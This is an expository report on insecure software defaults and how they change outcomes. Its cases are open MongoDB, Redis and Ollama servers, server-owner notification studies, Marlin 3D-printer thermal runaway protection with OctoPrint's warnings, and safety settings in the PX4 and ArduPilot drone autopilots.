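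Vulnerability databases sometimes include insecure defaults. CIRCL's *Initialization of a Resource with an Insecure Default*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 404 of them. One concerns Misskey, an open-source social network. Its developers had added a setting to stop attackers from getting around the limit on login attempts, but shipped it with an unsafe value. According to CIRCL's *CWE 1188*, they fixed the problem in December 2025 by reversing the default. Databases can also differ in what they include. The Ollama researchers cite an entry in a Chinese vulnerability database for unauthorised access to Ollama, a problem that the security company NSFOCUS attributes to misconfiguration.

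### Telling the owners

Researchers who find open servers can also write to warn the owners. Such a warning concerns the owner's own machine and arrives after the mistake, so it should be harder to ignore than a sentence in a manual.

Controlled studies have found that such notices help. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) describes a trial on websites where scammers had placed misleading documents. Owners or hosts removed 29.6% of the documents after a notice, compared with 6.1% without one. Hennig, Veit and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 581 compromised German websites and also found that owners who received any notice were significantly more likely to fix the problem.

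Both trials concerned sites that somebody had already abused. The results for unsafe settings are weaker. In *Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale*, a randomised experiment on badly configured website encryption, notices alone had a moderate effect, similar to or smaller than that of notices about other security problems.

Chen and van der Ham-de Vos (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification*, reviewed large notification campaigns from the previous decade. The share of problems fixed varied enormously:

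| Problem | How the owners heard | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfigured servers for internet-connected devices | Email | 2.25% |
| Industrial control systems and other exposed network equipment | Email | Up to 18% |
| Websites with a data protection misconfiguration | Email | 33.9% |
| Websites with a data protection misconfiguration | Letter | 76.3% |
| Home internet customers with an exposed service | Email from their internet provider | 75.1% |
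| Home internet customers with an exposed service | Provider restricted their connection | 86.6% |

These percentages include repairs that owners would have made anyway, and the problems differ in how hard they are to fix, so the table doesn't rank the methods exactly. The two rows on data protection are easier to compare because they come from a single randomised experiment, *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, which covered 4,754 websites. Letters did more than twice as well as emails, but the misconfiguration also exposed these owners to legal liability, and an owner with an open server may see less reason to act.

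Much of the difficulty in warning server owners is finding them. A scan produces a numerical address, which usually belongs to a hosting company rather than the person who set up the server. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos report that emails often bounce, end up in spam filters or reach somebody who can't fix the problem. *Make notifications great again* reached a similar conclusion but found that notices significantly increased repairs among the people they reached. An internet provider already knows who its customers are, which may be why its emails did so well. When it also restricts the connection until the customer fixes the problem, the customer can't simply ignore the notice.

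Karl and colleagues faced the same difficulty. They sent large cloud companies lists of the open servers on their networks. They also wrote to other owners when a server's security certificate included a domain name, but many servers had no such certificate.

Even a campaign that reached every owner would soon be out of date. In the Ollama scans, about 775 new addresses appeared each day and 761 disappeared, so roughly 6% of the total changed daily. For this reason, Xu and colleagues favour safer defaults and alerts from hosting companies over one-off notices. Ten companies hosted 47% of the open Ollama servers, weighted by how long each server stayed online. These companies could check for new ones continuously, but they might not. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a study of companies that host many customers' websites on shared servers, found that many such companies do not closely monitor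 abuse or make their customers fix it.

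## What changed when MongoDB changed its default

A maintainer who changes a default can protect later operators without contacting them, unlike a researcher who sends out notices. MongoDB's developers changed its default in two steps, in versions 2.6 and 3.6. Several companies have counted open MongoDB servers since 2015. Their counts show a very large fall, but they don't show how much of it the new default caused.

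### A one-line change that took years

Early versions of MongoDB listened on all of the machine's network addresses and didn't ask for a login. Nakano, a user, told the developers that this was "a little bit danger default setting" and asked whether the database could listen only on localhost. Shtylman, in *mongodb 10gen debian package listens on all interfaces by default*, made the same request for one of MongoDB's Linux packages, asking the developers to "lockdown as much as possible and only expose if the user requests it". *It's the Data, Stupid!*, a 2015 post by Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, dates Shtylman's request to February 2012. The developers took a little over two years to act on it.

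Changing the default took one line. The volunteers who package software for Fedora, a free operating system, had already made the change in March 2011, when *make mongod bind to localhost by default* (McCallum, 2011) added the line to Fedora's settings file for MongoDB. For about three years, people who got the database from Fedora had a safer default than people who got it from its developers.

MongoDB's developers eventually changed the default, starting with their most popular Linux packages. Other copies kept the open setting until version 3.6, according to MongoDB's manual.

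| Version | MongoDB's official Linux packages | Other copies from MongoDB, such as a plain download |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | Every address | Every address |
| 2.6 to 3.4 | Same machine only | Every address |
| 3.6 onwards | Same machine only | Same machine only |

Shodan found that version 2.4.14, a maintenance release from April 2015, still listened on all network interfaces by default. Operators who stayed on the 2.4 series therefore kept the unsafe default after a safer one existed, even if they installed updates.

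A default set by one line in a file is also easy to lose. In January 2015, a Fedora packager tidying MongoDB's settings accidentally disabled McCallum's line after misunderstanding the documentation, which said that the database listened on "all local ips by default", meaning every address the machine has. In *MongoDB Security & Defaults*, Brown (2015) pointed out the change after reading a news story about open databases. Three days later the packager, Skalický (2015), restored the line in *Revert bind_ip change in configuration files from version 2.6.6-4*. The mistake reached only Fedora's development version, so it probably exposed few people.

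Another developer told Brown that the risk had been "nil", because Fedora doesn't start the database automatically and its firewall would block outside connections anyway. That is true of a machine left as installed, but people who install a database generally start it, and some open the firewall to let another machine connect.

Version 3.6 made this kind of accident harmless by moving the default from the settings file into the program. Gutierrez pointed out in *Update mongodb.conf to match current bindIpAll and bindIp behavior* that a comment in the old file told users to disable the local-only line to listen on all addresses, which no longer worked under 3.6. According to antirez, Redis users tended to delete such a line when it got in their way. If a MongoDB operator did the same after 3.6, the database would still accept connections only from the local machine. To expose it, the operator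 would have to write the open setting into the file.

### The first counts

In July 2015, Shodan listed nearly 30,000 MongoDB servers that were open to anyone and held 595 terabytes of data in total. Most were on cloud machines, and Shodan guessed that cloud companies' ready-made images contained old versions of the database.

A month later BinaryEdge, a Swiss security company, sent its own requests to MongoDB servers across the internet. BigDATAwire's *Security Survey* (2015) reported that it found 39,134 that required no login and 7,267 that did. BinaryEdge told The Register (2015) that it had analysed the names of databases but not looked at the data in them. In response to the survey, a vice president of MongoDB said there was "no security issue with MongoDB", because the product included extensive protections and the problem was how users configured it.

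By December the number of open servers had risen to at least 35,000, according to Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!* The most common version was 3.0.7, with 3,010 servers. Shodan had expected the safer default in newer versions to solve the problem gradually. It now concluded that many people were changing the setting, or perhaps upgrading the program while keeping an old settings file. But version 3.0.7 was still open by default for anyone who hadn't used one of the official Linux packages, so some operators may have just been using the default settings.

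Publicity doesn't seem to have helped much either. In February 2015, students at Saarland University in Germany made headlines by reporting about 40,000 exposed MongoDB databases. Ten months later there were still 36,000, according to the blogger Dissent's *Despite warnings earlier this year, tens of thousands of databases continue to leak* (2015).

### The ransom attacks of 2017

At the end of 2016, attackers began deleting the contents of open MongoDB databases and leaving ransom notes. They attacked more than 33,000 databases within weeks, according to SecurityWeek's *MongoDB Tightens Security Amid New Database Attacks*. Krebs on Security (2017) blamed the default settings, which let anyone read or delete the data. By then, a plain download still had those defaults, but the official Linux packages did not.

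The security company Rapid7 surveyed the internet that January and found about 56,000 MongoDB servers. Attackers were already holding half of them, about 28,000, for ransom. The true numbers were probably higher, because the survey never tried to log in, skipped networks whose owners had asked to be left out, and was blocked by many others. All the servers held for ransom must have been open to the attackers in some way, so the safer packages had not made open databases rare almost three years after version 2.6.

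The attacks returned at the end of the summer, when three new groups hit more than 26,000 databases in less than a week. Victor Gevers, a security researcher who helped victims as a volunteer, and his colleagues kept a shared list that grew to nearly 76,000 attacks. The list includes repeat attacks on owners who restored their data without closing the database. Gevers told SecurityWeek that new databases were escaping if Shodan had not yet indexed them, so some attackers apparently found targets through the same search engine that researchers used to count them.

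Gevers and colleagues helped 126 victims in the first wave, and one incident involved the data of hundreds of thousands of patients. The ransom notes usually promised to return a copy of the data, but the researchers found that the attackers had erased it. Ransom payments are a poor measure of these losses, because owners who refuse to pay still lose their data, as do many who pay. *All your (data)base are belong to us* studied similar attacks on other databases between 2021 and 2024. It traced payments worth only $498,000 for more than 60,000 compromised servers, though it notes that the true revenue could be up to 39 times higher.

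### What version 3.6 left to the operator

In September 2017, during the second wave of attacks, Davi Ottenheimer, who led product security at MongoDB, announced in *Update: How to Avoid a Malicious Attack That Ransoms Your Data* (2017) that the upcoming version would listen only on localhost by default. The company also added a warning to its download page for copies that still had the open setting.

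As expected, the change broke some existing setups. On the issue tracker of JBoss, a family of open-source projects, a developer reported that a demonstration could no longer reach its database, and proposed either changing the settings or staying on version 3.4. In *Upgrading mongo locally using docker not working*, a user whose programs all timed out after the upgrade fixed this by setting the database to listen on every address again. Jupyter users had similarly removed their new password.

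MongoDB made the new default easy to undo. Spencer J's announcement of the change gave two ways to reverse it, but asked readers to follow the company's security checklist first. The release notes left out that advice. Somebody filed a request with MongoDB to add it, because a reader who reopened the database to remote connections without first creating a password could let in strangers.

The login stayed optional. In TNW's *MongoDB 3.6 comes hardened against database ransomware by default* (2017), Eliot Horowitz, MongoDB's chief technology officer, said that if users turned on networking without authentication, "we can't help you at that point." MongoDB could have helped them by making the database refuse to start in that state, as RavenDB does in production. MongoDB's current manual page, *IP Binding in Self-Managed Deployments*, still describes the 3.6 default, and operators who run their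 own servers still have to turn the login on.

MongoDB doesn't let customers of Atlas, the hosted version of its database, disable the login. This lock holds because the company runs the servers and customers can't edit the code.

### From 84% to 1.5%

In the most recent count, *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back* (Morag, 2026), the security company Flare used Shodan to find more than 200,000 MongoDB servers, of which about 3,100 were open to anyone. Attackers had wiped 1,416 of the open servers and left ransom notes, usually demanding about $500.

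| Date | Who counted | How | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Shodan | Its own crawl of the internet | Nearly 30,000 open |
| August 2015 | BinaryEdge | Requests sent to each server | 39,134 open, 7,267 with a login |
| December 2015 | Shodan | Its own crawl | At least 35,000 open |
| January 2017 | Rapid7 | Internet survey without login attempts | About 56,000 servers, half held to ransom |
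| January 2026 | Flare | Search of Shodan's listings | Over 200,000 servers, about 3,100 open, 1,416 of them wiped |

In August 2015, 84% of the servers that BinaryEdge classified were open (39,134 of 46,401). In January 2026, the share was about 1.5%.

The two percentages are not strictly comparable. BinaryEdge counted servers that answered its requests, whereas Morag started from everything that Shodan listed as MongoDB. Only about 100,000 of those servers disclosed any operational information, and 3% of that group were open. If Shodan's listings also include many hosted Atlas servers, which always require a login, the open share would have fallen even if people who run their own servers had become no more careful.

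The number of open servers is a better guide because it doesn't depend on how many protected servers a scan finds. Shodan's listings fell from nearly 30,000 open servers to about 3,100, a drop of roughly 90%. Scanners' counts differ, and BinaryEdge found 30% more open servers than Shodan had found a month earlier, but that difference is far too small to explain the drop.

The cause of the drop is harder to establish. The safe default probably contributed, since it removed the easiest way to expose a database by accident, but the number of open servers rose in the second half of 2015, when part of the protection was already in place. Ducklin reported in *MongoDB ransom threats step up from blackmail to full-on wiping* that even after version 3.6, Gevers found many tens of thousands of exposed databases in a single year.

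If the default worked, we would expect a delay of some years, because a new default reaches only people who install a new version. Elasticsearch, another database, introduced strong default passwords in version 8.0, in February 2022. *All your (data)base are belong to us* found that two and a half years later, only 7.6% of Elasticsearch servers ran version 8.0 or later. Safer versions don't protect everyone. Among the servers that attackers held to ransom, 11% of the Elasticsearch servers and 98% of the MySQL servers ran versions with more secure installation procedures.

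Other things changed during the same years. Cloud companies offer firewalls that can block strangers from a database whatever its settings, and these counts don't measure how many owners use them. Some owners moved to hosted databases. The attacks of 2017 publicized the problem far more than the students' warning had, and gave owners a much stronger reason to pay attention.

The attackers also reduced the count of open servers, because an owner whose database has been wiped may shut the server down or set a password. Part of the fall in exposure may therefore be a result of harm that had already happened. Separating these causes would require comparing open and protected servers by version and installation method, but Shodan's list of versions in December 2015 covered only the open ones.

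The smaller number also does not mean that an open database has become safer. Morag's team left decoy databases open in several places, and within a few days all of them contained a ransom note. Morag suggests that owners of the 1,684 open databases without a note may have paid, which at $500 each would come to $842,000. Simpler explanations include that the databases had only just come online or that their owners had restored the data from a backup.

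### Container images that restore the open setting

Many people no longer install MongoDB from a package. They download a *container image*, a bundle with the database and everything it needs, and run it with a tool such as Docker. A container behaves in some ways like a separate machine, so if the database inside it listens only on localhost, even programs on the computer running the container can't connect in the ordinary way. This gives image makers a practical reason to undo MongoDB's safe default.

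Over three months, Morag found 763 images on Docker Hub, a public image library, that set MongoDB to listen on every address without turning on the login. They came from 30 accounts. Most seemed to be personal or experimental and had a few hundred downloads, but two had more than 15,000 each. Morag searched for only one form of the setting, so there are probably more. A download doesn't necessarily lead to an exposed server, and Morag didn't trace any of the 3,100 open databases back to these images.

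With an image like this, the data becomes reachable only once the operator also connects the container's port to the outside, which people commonly do so that their own programs can use the database. MongoDB's own container tutorial connects the port in its first command and sets no password, though it recommends a different image for production use. This can happen without the image's maker or the operator doing anything that looks reckless. The maker lets the database accept connections from outside the container, the operator opens the container to the network, and each may assume that the other has set up a login.

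*MongoDB docker image init script with user provided credentials* (badri, 2018), a start-up script that a repackager adapted for a MongoDB image, comes close to preventing this. According to a comment in the script, version 3.6 listens only on localhost, and the next few lines open the database to every address unless the operator has chosen otherwise. The script turns on the login if the operator supplies both a username and a password, and stops with an error if the operator supplies only one. If the operator supplies neither, the database starts with no login. Stopping with an error in that case too would have given users of the image a protection that MongoDB itself doesn't provide.

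### Redis and Amazon S3

Redis's history makes it harder to credit the default alone for MongoDB's improvement. In August 2015, when Redis listened on every address and had no password by default, BinaryEdge found more than 35,000 open Redis servers. SecurityWeek reported that about 10,000 servers in that survey ran version 2.6 or older, which Redis's developers had already told people not to use. Version 3.2 then introduced protected mode, a safe default that rejects connections from other machines.

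Censys (2022) found that 39,405 of the 350,675 Redis servers on the public internet, or 11%, were open. Almost half of the open ones showed signs of an attempted compromise. The number of open servers had not fallen in the seven years since BinaryEdge's survey. The share may well have fallen, but nobody knows how many protected Redis servers there were in 2015. Scan results vary a great deal, and Trend Micro had found just over 8,000 unsecured servers in 2020. Trend Micro explains that administrators can switch protected mode off or get around it by telling Redis to listen on every address. The open servers in the Censys scan were therefore probably either old or ones whose protection an operator or repackager had removed.

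Amazon had more control over the defaults of S3, its file storage service, whose customers had often exposed private files by mistake. In April 2023 it began blocking public access to new storage areas by default. Because Amazon runs the service itself, the change applied to every new storage area without anyone installing an update, and no repackager could distribute a version without it. Customers can still turn the block off, and Amazon did not extend the change to existing storage areas.

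## 3D-printer firmware and protection against overheating

Most people who buy a 3D printer get its firmware from the manufacturer. Many manufacturers build that firmware from Marlin, an open-source project, and choose the settings before they sell the printer. Marlin has had protection against overheating since 2014, but for years several manufacturers sold printers with it missing or switched off.

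### How a printer overheats

A typical home 3D printer melts plastic in a hot nozzle and lays it down in layers, often on a heated plate called the bed. A small metal block attached to the nozzle holds an electric heater and a thermistor, a sensor whose electrical resistance changes with temperature. The firmware compares the thermistor's reading with a target, perhaps 200 °C, and gives the heater more power when the reading is too low.

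If the thermistor slips out of the heater block, it measures room air, and the firmware keeps heating the already hot block because the reading never gets near the target. Printer owners call this *thermal runaway*. A commenter on Hackaday's *3D Printer Tragedy Claims a Life* (2016) reported seeing it on a printer from 2012, where the control program showed 22 °C while the plastic parts touching the nozzle burned.

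The heater can come loose too. Hackaday (2016) described a printer owner who checked the first layer of a print, left for work and came home two hours later to smoke and a ruined machine. The heater had apparently vibrated out of the block. As the block cooled, the printer sent more and more power to the heater, now hanging in the air, until it caught fire. The printer was mostly metal, so the fire had little to burn.

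Owners often aren't there to notice a printer overheating. Adair, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns Associated with 3D Printing and 3D Printed Consumer Products*, a staff report from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, expected little supervision because printing takes a long time and needs little from the user.

### Marlin's check, second by second

Marlin always stops the printer if a temperature reading falls outside a fixed range. This catches a broken thermistor wire, which produces an impossibly low reading, but not a loose thermistor, which can read room temperature and still be within the range.

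The runaway check compares the reading with the target instead. Marlin's *Configuration adv*, the file that holds the detailed settings, allows the nozzle a drop of 4 °C and a waiting period of 40 seconds. The code, which a user posted in the forum thread *And not so hot*, works like this:

1. Once the nozzle has reached its target, the firmware starts watching the reading.
2. Whenever the reading is no more than 4 °C below the target, the firmware restarts a 40-second timer.
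3. While the reading is lower than that, the timer keeps running.
4. If the timer runs out, the firmware reports an error and halts the machine.

In the example below, which uses invented temperatures, the target is 200 °C, the thermistor falls out completely, and the heater block gains 2 °C per second at full power.

| Seconds after the thermistor falls out | Reading | Actual temperature of the block | What the firmware does |
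|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 °C | 200 °C | Restarts the timer for the last time |
| 1 | 183 °C | 202 °C | Raises the power; the timer keeps running |
| 10 | 88 °C | 220 °C | Keeps heating |
| 20 | 46 °C | 240 °C | Keeps heating |
| 40 | 25 °C | 280 °C | Reports thermal runaway and halts |

The block gets 80 °C too hot before it cools. Without the check, it would pass 400 °C after 100 seconds if it kept heating at the same rate, but in practice the rise would slow as the block lost more heat to the air.

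A shorter waiting period would stop the heater sooner, but would also ruin more prints when a fan or draught briefly cooled the nozzle. According to the file, users who get false alarms should increase the permitted drop, the waiting period or both. A user can therefore greatly weaken the protection without switching it off.

The check can also miss a thermistor that has only partly come loose, because it triggers only when the heater can't bring the reading back up. If the target is 200 °C and the thermistor reads 20 °C too low, the firmware heats the block to 220 °C, the reading returns to 200 °C, and the firmware raises no alarm.

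A second check covers the warm-up, before the nozzle reaches its target temperature. An early version of Marlin gave the nozzle 16 seconds to gain 4 °C. Marlin's developers later added a warm-up check for the bed, which Marlin's *Update Thermal Protection Documentation* sets to 2 °C in 60 seconds. *Thermal Runaway (3D Printer)* (O'Connell, 2020) suggests that owners test their printers by taking the thermistor out of a cold block, setting a target of 185 °C and waiting about a minute for an error. This tests only the warm-up check, since the reading never reaches the target, so a printer could pass without having the check that runs during a print.

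### When the protection became the default

In the forum thread *OctoPrint tells me that my printer's firmware lacks mandatory safety features*, a user who had gone through the history of the Marlin firmware dated its thermal runaway protection to June or July 2014. In about 2015, the Marlin developer Lahteine made the protection easier to use. His change, *Combine thermal runaway and watch-period*, reduced it to one switch for the nozzles and one for the bed, and tied the nozzle's warm-up check to the nozzle switch.

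The switches were probably on by default by December 2016, because the developer of OctoPrint, a program for controlling printers, regarded the original copy of Marlin 1.1.0-RC8, from that month, as safe. The exact date of the change is harder to determine.

Lahteine also added checks that warn about outdated settings files when somebody builds the firmware. According to PrintPal's *3D printing safety guide*, Marlin now displays a "Safety Alert!" when built without overheating protection. But the manufacturer usually builds the firmware for a commercial printer, so the buyer never sees the message.

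### Printers sold without it

Wanhao, a printer maker, seems to have copied Marlin before it had overheating protection. The user who dated the protection compared the published firmware of the Wanhao Duplicator i3 Plus with Marlin's history and concluded that it came from a version of about 9 February 2014, several months before the protection was added. The firmware of the older Duplicator i3 was probably similar. Other companies sold the i3 under their own names, so Marlin reached some buyers through two companies. In December 2016, Hackaday (2016) recommended one of these rebranded printers and expected many people to get one as a present.

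Anet's A8 also shipped without overheating protection at first. The A8 firmware that OctoPrint looks for has 25 May 2016 in its name, a date almost two years after Marlin added the protection.

Anycubic's published source code for early versions of its i3 Mega used Marlin 1.1.0-RC8, which was recent enough to include the overheating protection, but both switches for it were disabled. Anycubic had replaced a safe default with an unsafe one, like the people who made container images that undid MongoDB's local-only setting. Anycubic's reasons are unclear.

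Unlike MongoDB's settings, Marlin's take effect only when someone builds the firmware, so the buyer of an unprotected printer has to get and install a new version. One owner wrote in the OctoPrint thread that the manufacturers of two printers had supplied only compiled firmware, without the settings file. The owner tried to build a replacement but found that Marlin didn't list one printer's circuit board.

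The missing protection was a configuration hazard for Anycubic, but it was closer to a product defect for most buyers, who had never chosen the setting and couldn't easily change it. This makes the argument that operators should bear the risk much weaker here than for databases, and raises the question of the manufacturer's product liability.

### What the reported fires show

People often connect the Anet A8 with a death. Fabbaloo's *Understanding Thermal Runaway* (2025) reports from memory that an A8 caught fire and ignited hairspray and then a magician's flash paper, killing someone. The details resemble those of a fire in Lincoln, England, that killed a 17-year-old in December 2015.

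Reports of the inquest instead describe a fire started by gas from hairspray. The Lincolnite's *Inquest hears Lincoln teen died in fire after using hairspray* (2016) says the teenager had used hairspray to make a print stick to the bed, and propane from the spray built up in a small office over several hours. The coroner concluded that an electric spark or the printer's hot plate ignited the gas, which then set fire to flash paper stored nearby. The BBC's *3D printer spark 'may have caused Lincoln magic shop death blast'* also mentions a spark from the printer or a power supply. Neither report names the printer model or mentions a loose sensor or an overheating fault. The fire also happened five months before the date in the A8's firmware name. There is no good reason to attribute this death to missing firmware protection.

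*3D Printer Safety at Issue, Again* (Fabbaloo, 2018) relays an owner's account of an A8 printer that burst into flames and was a total loss. *3D Printer Safety* (Fabbaloo, December 2018) describes another A8 fire, but the owner had heavily modified that printer and the cause seemed to be a short circuit, which Marlin's check might not have stopped.

In April 2018, the fire service in South Australia attributed a house fire to a faulty 3D printer. *Andrews Farm house fire update* (Freeman, 2018) put the damage at $200,000 and reported no injuries, but did not give the printer's model or the fault. Even the printer's involvement can be uncertain. *Austrian House Fire Sparks Debate* (Fabbaloo, 2024) describes a fire that a newspaper blamed on a 3D printer, possibly wrongly.

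### OctoPrint's warning

OctoPrint is an open-source program for controlling and monitoring a 3D printer through a web browser. Since version 1.3.7, it has warned owners when it detects firmware with a known safety problem. The warning comes from neither the printer's manufacturer nor the developers of the Marlin firmware.

OctoPrint can't inspect the firmware's settings directly, so it uses three kinds of clue, which OctoPrint's page for the plugin lists as separate checks. It can request the printer's identification and look for a name such as the Anet A8's. It can search the text that a printer sends when it connects, which is how it recognised older Anycubic machines from the name of their firmware's author. Some newer firmware also reports whether it has thermal protection, using 1 for yes and 0 for no.

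The first two methods work only if somebody has reported the printer model. OctoPrint's developer called the approach "basically a blacklist" and said that many altered copies of the firmware carry only the name "Marlin 1.0", so a printer can be unsafe even if no warning appears. The owner of a Tronxy X8 learned that the printer lacked overheating protection only after part of it had melted.

When OctoPrint recognises unsafe firmware, it shows a message in the sidebar with a link to a page on how a loose sensor can start a fire. There, OctoPrint advises owners to install safe firmware, fit a smoke alarm, keep a fire extinguisher nearby and never leave a running printer unattended. Owners can remove the message by fixing the firmware or disabling the plugin, but OctoPrint warns that those who disable the plugin are ignoring a real safety problem.

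OctoPrint's firmware warning, like a notice to the owner of an open server, is harder to ignore than a line in a manual, and it normally stays on the screen until somebody acts. But it reaches only OctoPrint users, and nobody seems to have measured how many of them changed their firmware. Some misunderstood the warning. One Anycubic owner reinstalled OctoPrint, and another user had to explain that this wouldn't change anything in the printer.

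Several manufacturers fixed their firmware, though it is rarely clear from the timing whether OctoPrint's warning was the reason. Monoprice added overheating protection to a later firmware version for its Mini Select. When a badly fitted thermistor came loose during one owner's print, the protection stopped the printer with a heating error. Anycubic told a customer that version 1.1.2 of its i3 Mega firmware had all the safety features, but because of a bug in OctoPrint, some owners who installed it still got the warning.

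The best circumstantial evidence concerns the Voxelab Aquila. The plugin's change log, reproduced in Safety's *octoprint firmwarecheck*, shows that version 2021.8.11 added a check for this printer. Voxelab built new firmware on 26 August 2021, about two weeks later if the version number is a date, and its release notes listed a fix for "the thermal runaway issue". OctoPrint's developer had also been emailing the company. But according to the OctoPrint thread, Voxelab hadn't explained how to tell the fixed firmware from unsafe versions, so owners who updated kept seeing the warning. In its last reported reply, in October, the company said it had passed the question to its engineers.

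Fixing one model also didn't guarantee that the next would be safe. Anycubic's later Mega Zero 2.0 reported a 0 for thermal protection. TH3D, which supplies alternative firmware, found that the printer protected its nozzle but not its bed. TH3D's testers disconnected the bed heater, set a target of 60 °C and got no error in more than 15 minutes. Marlin's bed check, with the 60-second setting, would have stopped the printer after about a minute.

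### Whether there are fewer fires

Fabbaloo says the protection has become a "de facto standard", which manufacturers once advertised and now include in every desktop printer of this type. It doesn't cite a survey, and "every" may be too strong, but buyers do seem to expect the protection now. If it is now standard, far fewer new printers are exposed to this kind of overheating than were ten years ago.

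No published fire or recall figures show how many fires the protection has prevented. Adair and colleagues list thermal runaway among the hazards of 3D printing but give no count of printer fires. Researchers could get a rough count by searching the notes that fire services write after each incident, as the Home Office did for *Number of dwelling fires in England with "air fryer" mentioned* (2023). That count would include fires that the printer didn't cause. To judge the protection, researchers would also need to know which firmware each printer ran and how many printers were in use.

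CPSC's *Bambu Lab Recalls A1 3D Printers* (2024) covers about 12,800 machines whose bed cable could short-circuit and spark if bent or damaged. A firmware check for loose sensors doesn't address that fault. The rebranded Wanhao that Hackaday recommended had a comparable problem. One owner saw smoke while the bed was heating and found a charred power connector. A bad connector can overheat while the bed's temperature reading looks normal.

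### When the heater won't switch off

The firmware turns the heater on and off through a switch, usually a transistor called a MOSFET. If this switch fails in the "on" position, current keeps flowing whatever the firmware does. Marlin may detect that the temperature is too high and halt the machine, but it can't use the failed switch to cut power to the heater.

Some OctoPrint users wanted the program to act as a second safeguard. It often runs on a separate small computer, which can cut the printer's power if the owner has installed the necessary hardware. OctoPrint's developer refused, arguing that the program gets its temperatures from the printer, so a loose thermistor would give it the same false reading, and that some owners would treat the feature as an excuse not to install safe firmware. One user replied that it could still help when the temperature reading is correct but a stuck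 power switch keeps the printer from turning off the heater.

Hardware can also protect against overheating. A thermal fuse on the heater block cuts the current when the block gets too hot, and a Hackaday commenter put its price at a dollar or two. Another option is a heater too weak to set fire to the plastic even at full power. This works without firmware, but a weaker heater takes longer to warm up and may not get hot enough for some plastics.

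## Drone software: optional limits and the removal of DJI's flight lock

A drone's autopilot, like a printer's firmware, compares sensor readings with a target and adjusts the hardware to match. It works out the aircraft's tilt, height and position from motion sensors, a compass and satellite navigation, and adjusts the motors many times a second. It can hold the drone still in a breeze, follow the pilot's stick movements or fly a planned route. Many pilots also use a *ground station*, a program on a laptop or tablet that displays flight data and sends commands to the drone.

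PX4 and ArduPilot, two leading open-source autopilots, offer two main kinds of protection. A *geofence* is a boundary that the aircraft should not cross, such as a cylinder around the take-off point. A *failsafe* is an automatic response to a fault, such as flying home when the radio signal is lost. Operators have to set up many of these protections themselves. DJI, whose firmware is closed, instead used a built-in lock that stopped its drones from flying in many restricted areas for about a decade. The company then replaced the lock with warnings that pilots can dismiss.

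### What the operator has to set

PX4 won't start the motors if the battery is nearly empty, even if the user hasn't configured anything. Most of the other protections in PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* depend on at least one decision by the operator.

| Danger | What PX4 can do | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lost radio signal | Hover, fly home, land or stop the motors | Choose the response, and sometimes set up the receiver so that PX4 can detect the loss |
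| Low battery before take-off | Keep the motors off | Nothing; this is on by default |
| Low battery in flight | Warn, land or fly home | Choose the response |
| Too little battery to get home | Turn back in time | Choose this option and, for many batteries, enter the capacity |
| Flying too far or too high | Warn, hover, fly home or land | Enter the limits; zero means no limit |
| Flying for too long | Fly home | Enter a time limit; this is off by default |

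The option for getting home compares the time needed for the return with the flight time left. Suppose a drone is five minutes from home and its battery lasts 25 minutes. If it turned back only at 10% charge, it would have two and a half minutes left and come down about halfway. This option would turn it back with at least five minutes of flight time left. But when PX4 measures the battery itself, the calculation requires the battery's capacity, which is unset by default. An operator who chooses this option but forgets to set the capacity gets no early return and no warning that it is missing. The drone still responds to a low charge in the ordinary way.

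A PX4 geofence also triggers only after the drone has crossed it. PX4's developers give the nominal stopping distance as *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the speed and *a* is the deceleration. A drone flying at 12 metres per second and decelerating at 3 m/s² travels another 24 metres. For boundaries that a drone must never cross, version 2.0 adds a second fence inside the first. This second fence is off by default, and PX4 doesn't check whether the operator has left enough room between the two.

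According to ArduPilot's *GeoFencing*, operators also turn on the fence themselves, set its limits and choose what happens at the boundary, which can be just a report. For planes, the only fence type selected by default is a shape that the operator has to draw and load from the ground station, so turning the fence on doesn't by itself create a boundary. QGroundControl's *Failsafes (ArduPilot)* describes settings that also let the operator choose the response to a low battery or lost contact with the ground station.

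Operators have good reasons to choose some of these settings themselves. Flying straight home is a sensible response to a lost signal over an open field, but not under a bridge. A legal limit on flight time in one country may not exist in another. Drones support the argument that maintainers can't foresee every use much better than a database without a password does. But that argument doesn't explain why a protection the operator has selected should fail silently. PX4's *Safety* tells newcomers that they will be "a lot safer in that first flight" if they configure the aircraft properly.

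### A message about a fence that wasn't there

In 2022, an ArduPilot user was testing a plane in a simulator with saved settings, one of which turned the geofence on automatically. The user had planned a route but had not drawn a fence, and still saw a message after take-off that the geofence was enabled. The user pointed out that a pilot might believe the message, which could be disastrous with a real plane. A switch on the pilot's radio controller could also "enable" a fence that didn't exist.

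Nobody was hurt because the plane was simulated. A contributor wrote a fix that warned the pilot and stopped the aircraft from arming, the step before take-off, if the fence was on but had no boundary. RavenDB's developers similarly prevented the database from starting without a login.

The misleading message was a bug that was possible only because the protection took two steps to set up and the software checked just one of them. The result could be worse than having no fence, because a pilot who trusts the message may fly closer to a road or a crowd than one who knows there is no fence.

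### Whom ArduPilot trusts

ArduPilot treats the ground station as trusted. According to its security guide, a ground station can switch off the motors in mid-air or fly the vehicle into the ground "as a matter of course". A stranger who can send messages over an unprotected link can do the same. The developers of the AI agent OpenClaw similarly treat its operator as trusted.

The boundary also determines what the developers accept as a security flaw. Most reports come from people who changed settings in the simulator until the vehicle crashed, or sent it invalid messages. The developers generally reject these because a trusted ground station could crash the vehicle anyway. They do want reports of corrupted data that makes the autopilot software itself freeze or crash.

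Operators can restrict who can send commands to the autopilot by turning on message signing for a connection. The ground station then adds to each message a code that only someone with the right secret key can produce, and the autopilot ignores unsigned messages on that connection. Signing doesn't work over USB, but operators can block commands sent through the USB port.

The developers trust inputs by default because the autopilot's hardware is limited. This reason is persuasive for sensors, because an autopilot has very little time to check each reading from a motion sensor and may have nothing to compare it with.

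Limited computing power explains much less about the ground station. ArduPilot already includes signing, so at least some of its hardware can evidently handle it. The harder problem is probably the key, which the drone and the ground station must share. If every copy of an open-source program came with the same key, anyone could look it up. ArduPilot could instead ask operators to create a key when they first connect, or to confirm that they want to fly without one. But a pilot who loses the key may be unable to send commands from the ground station.

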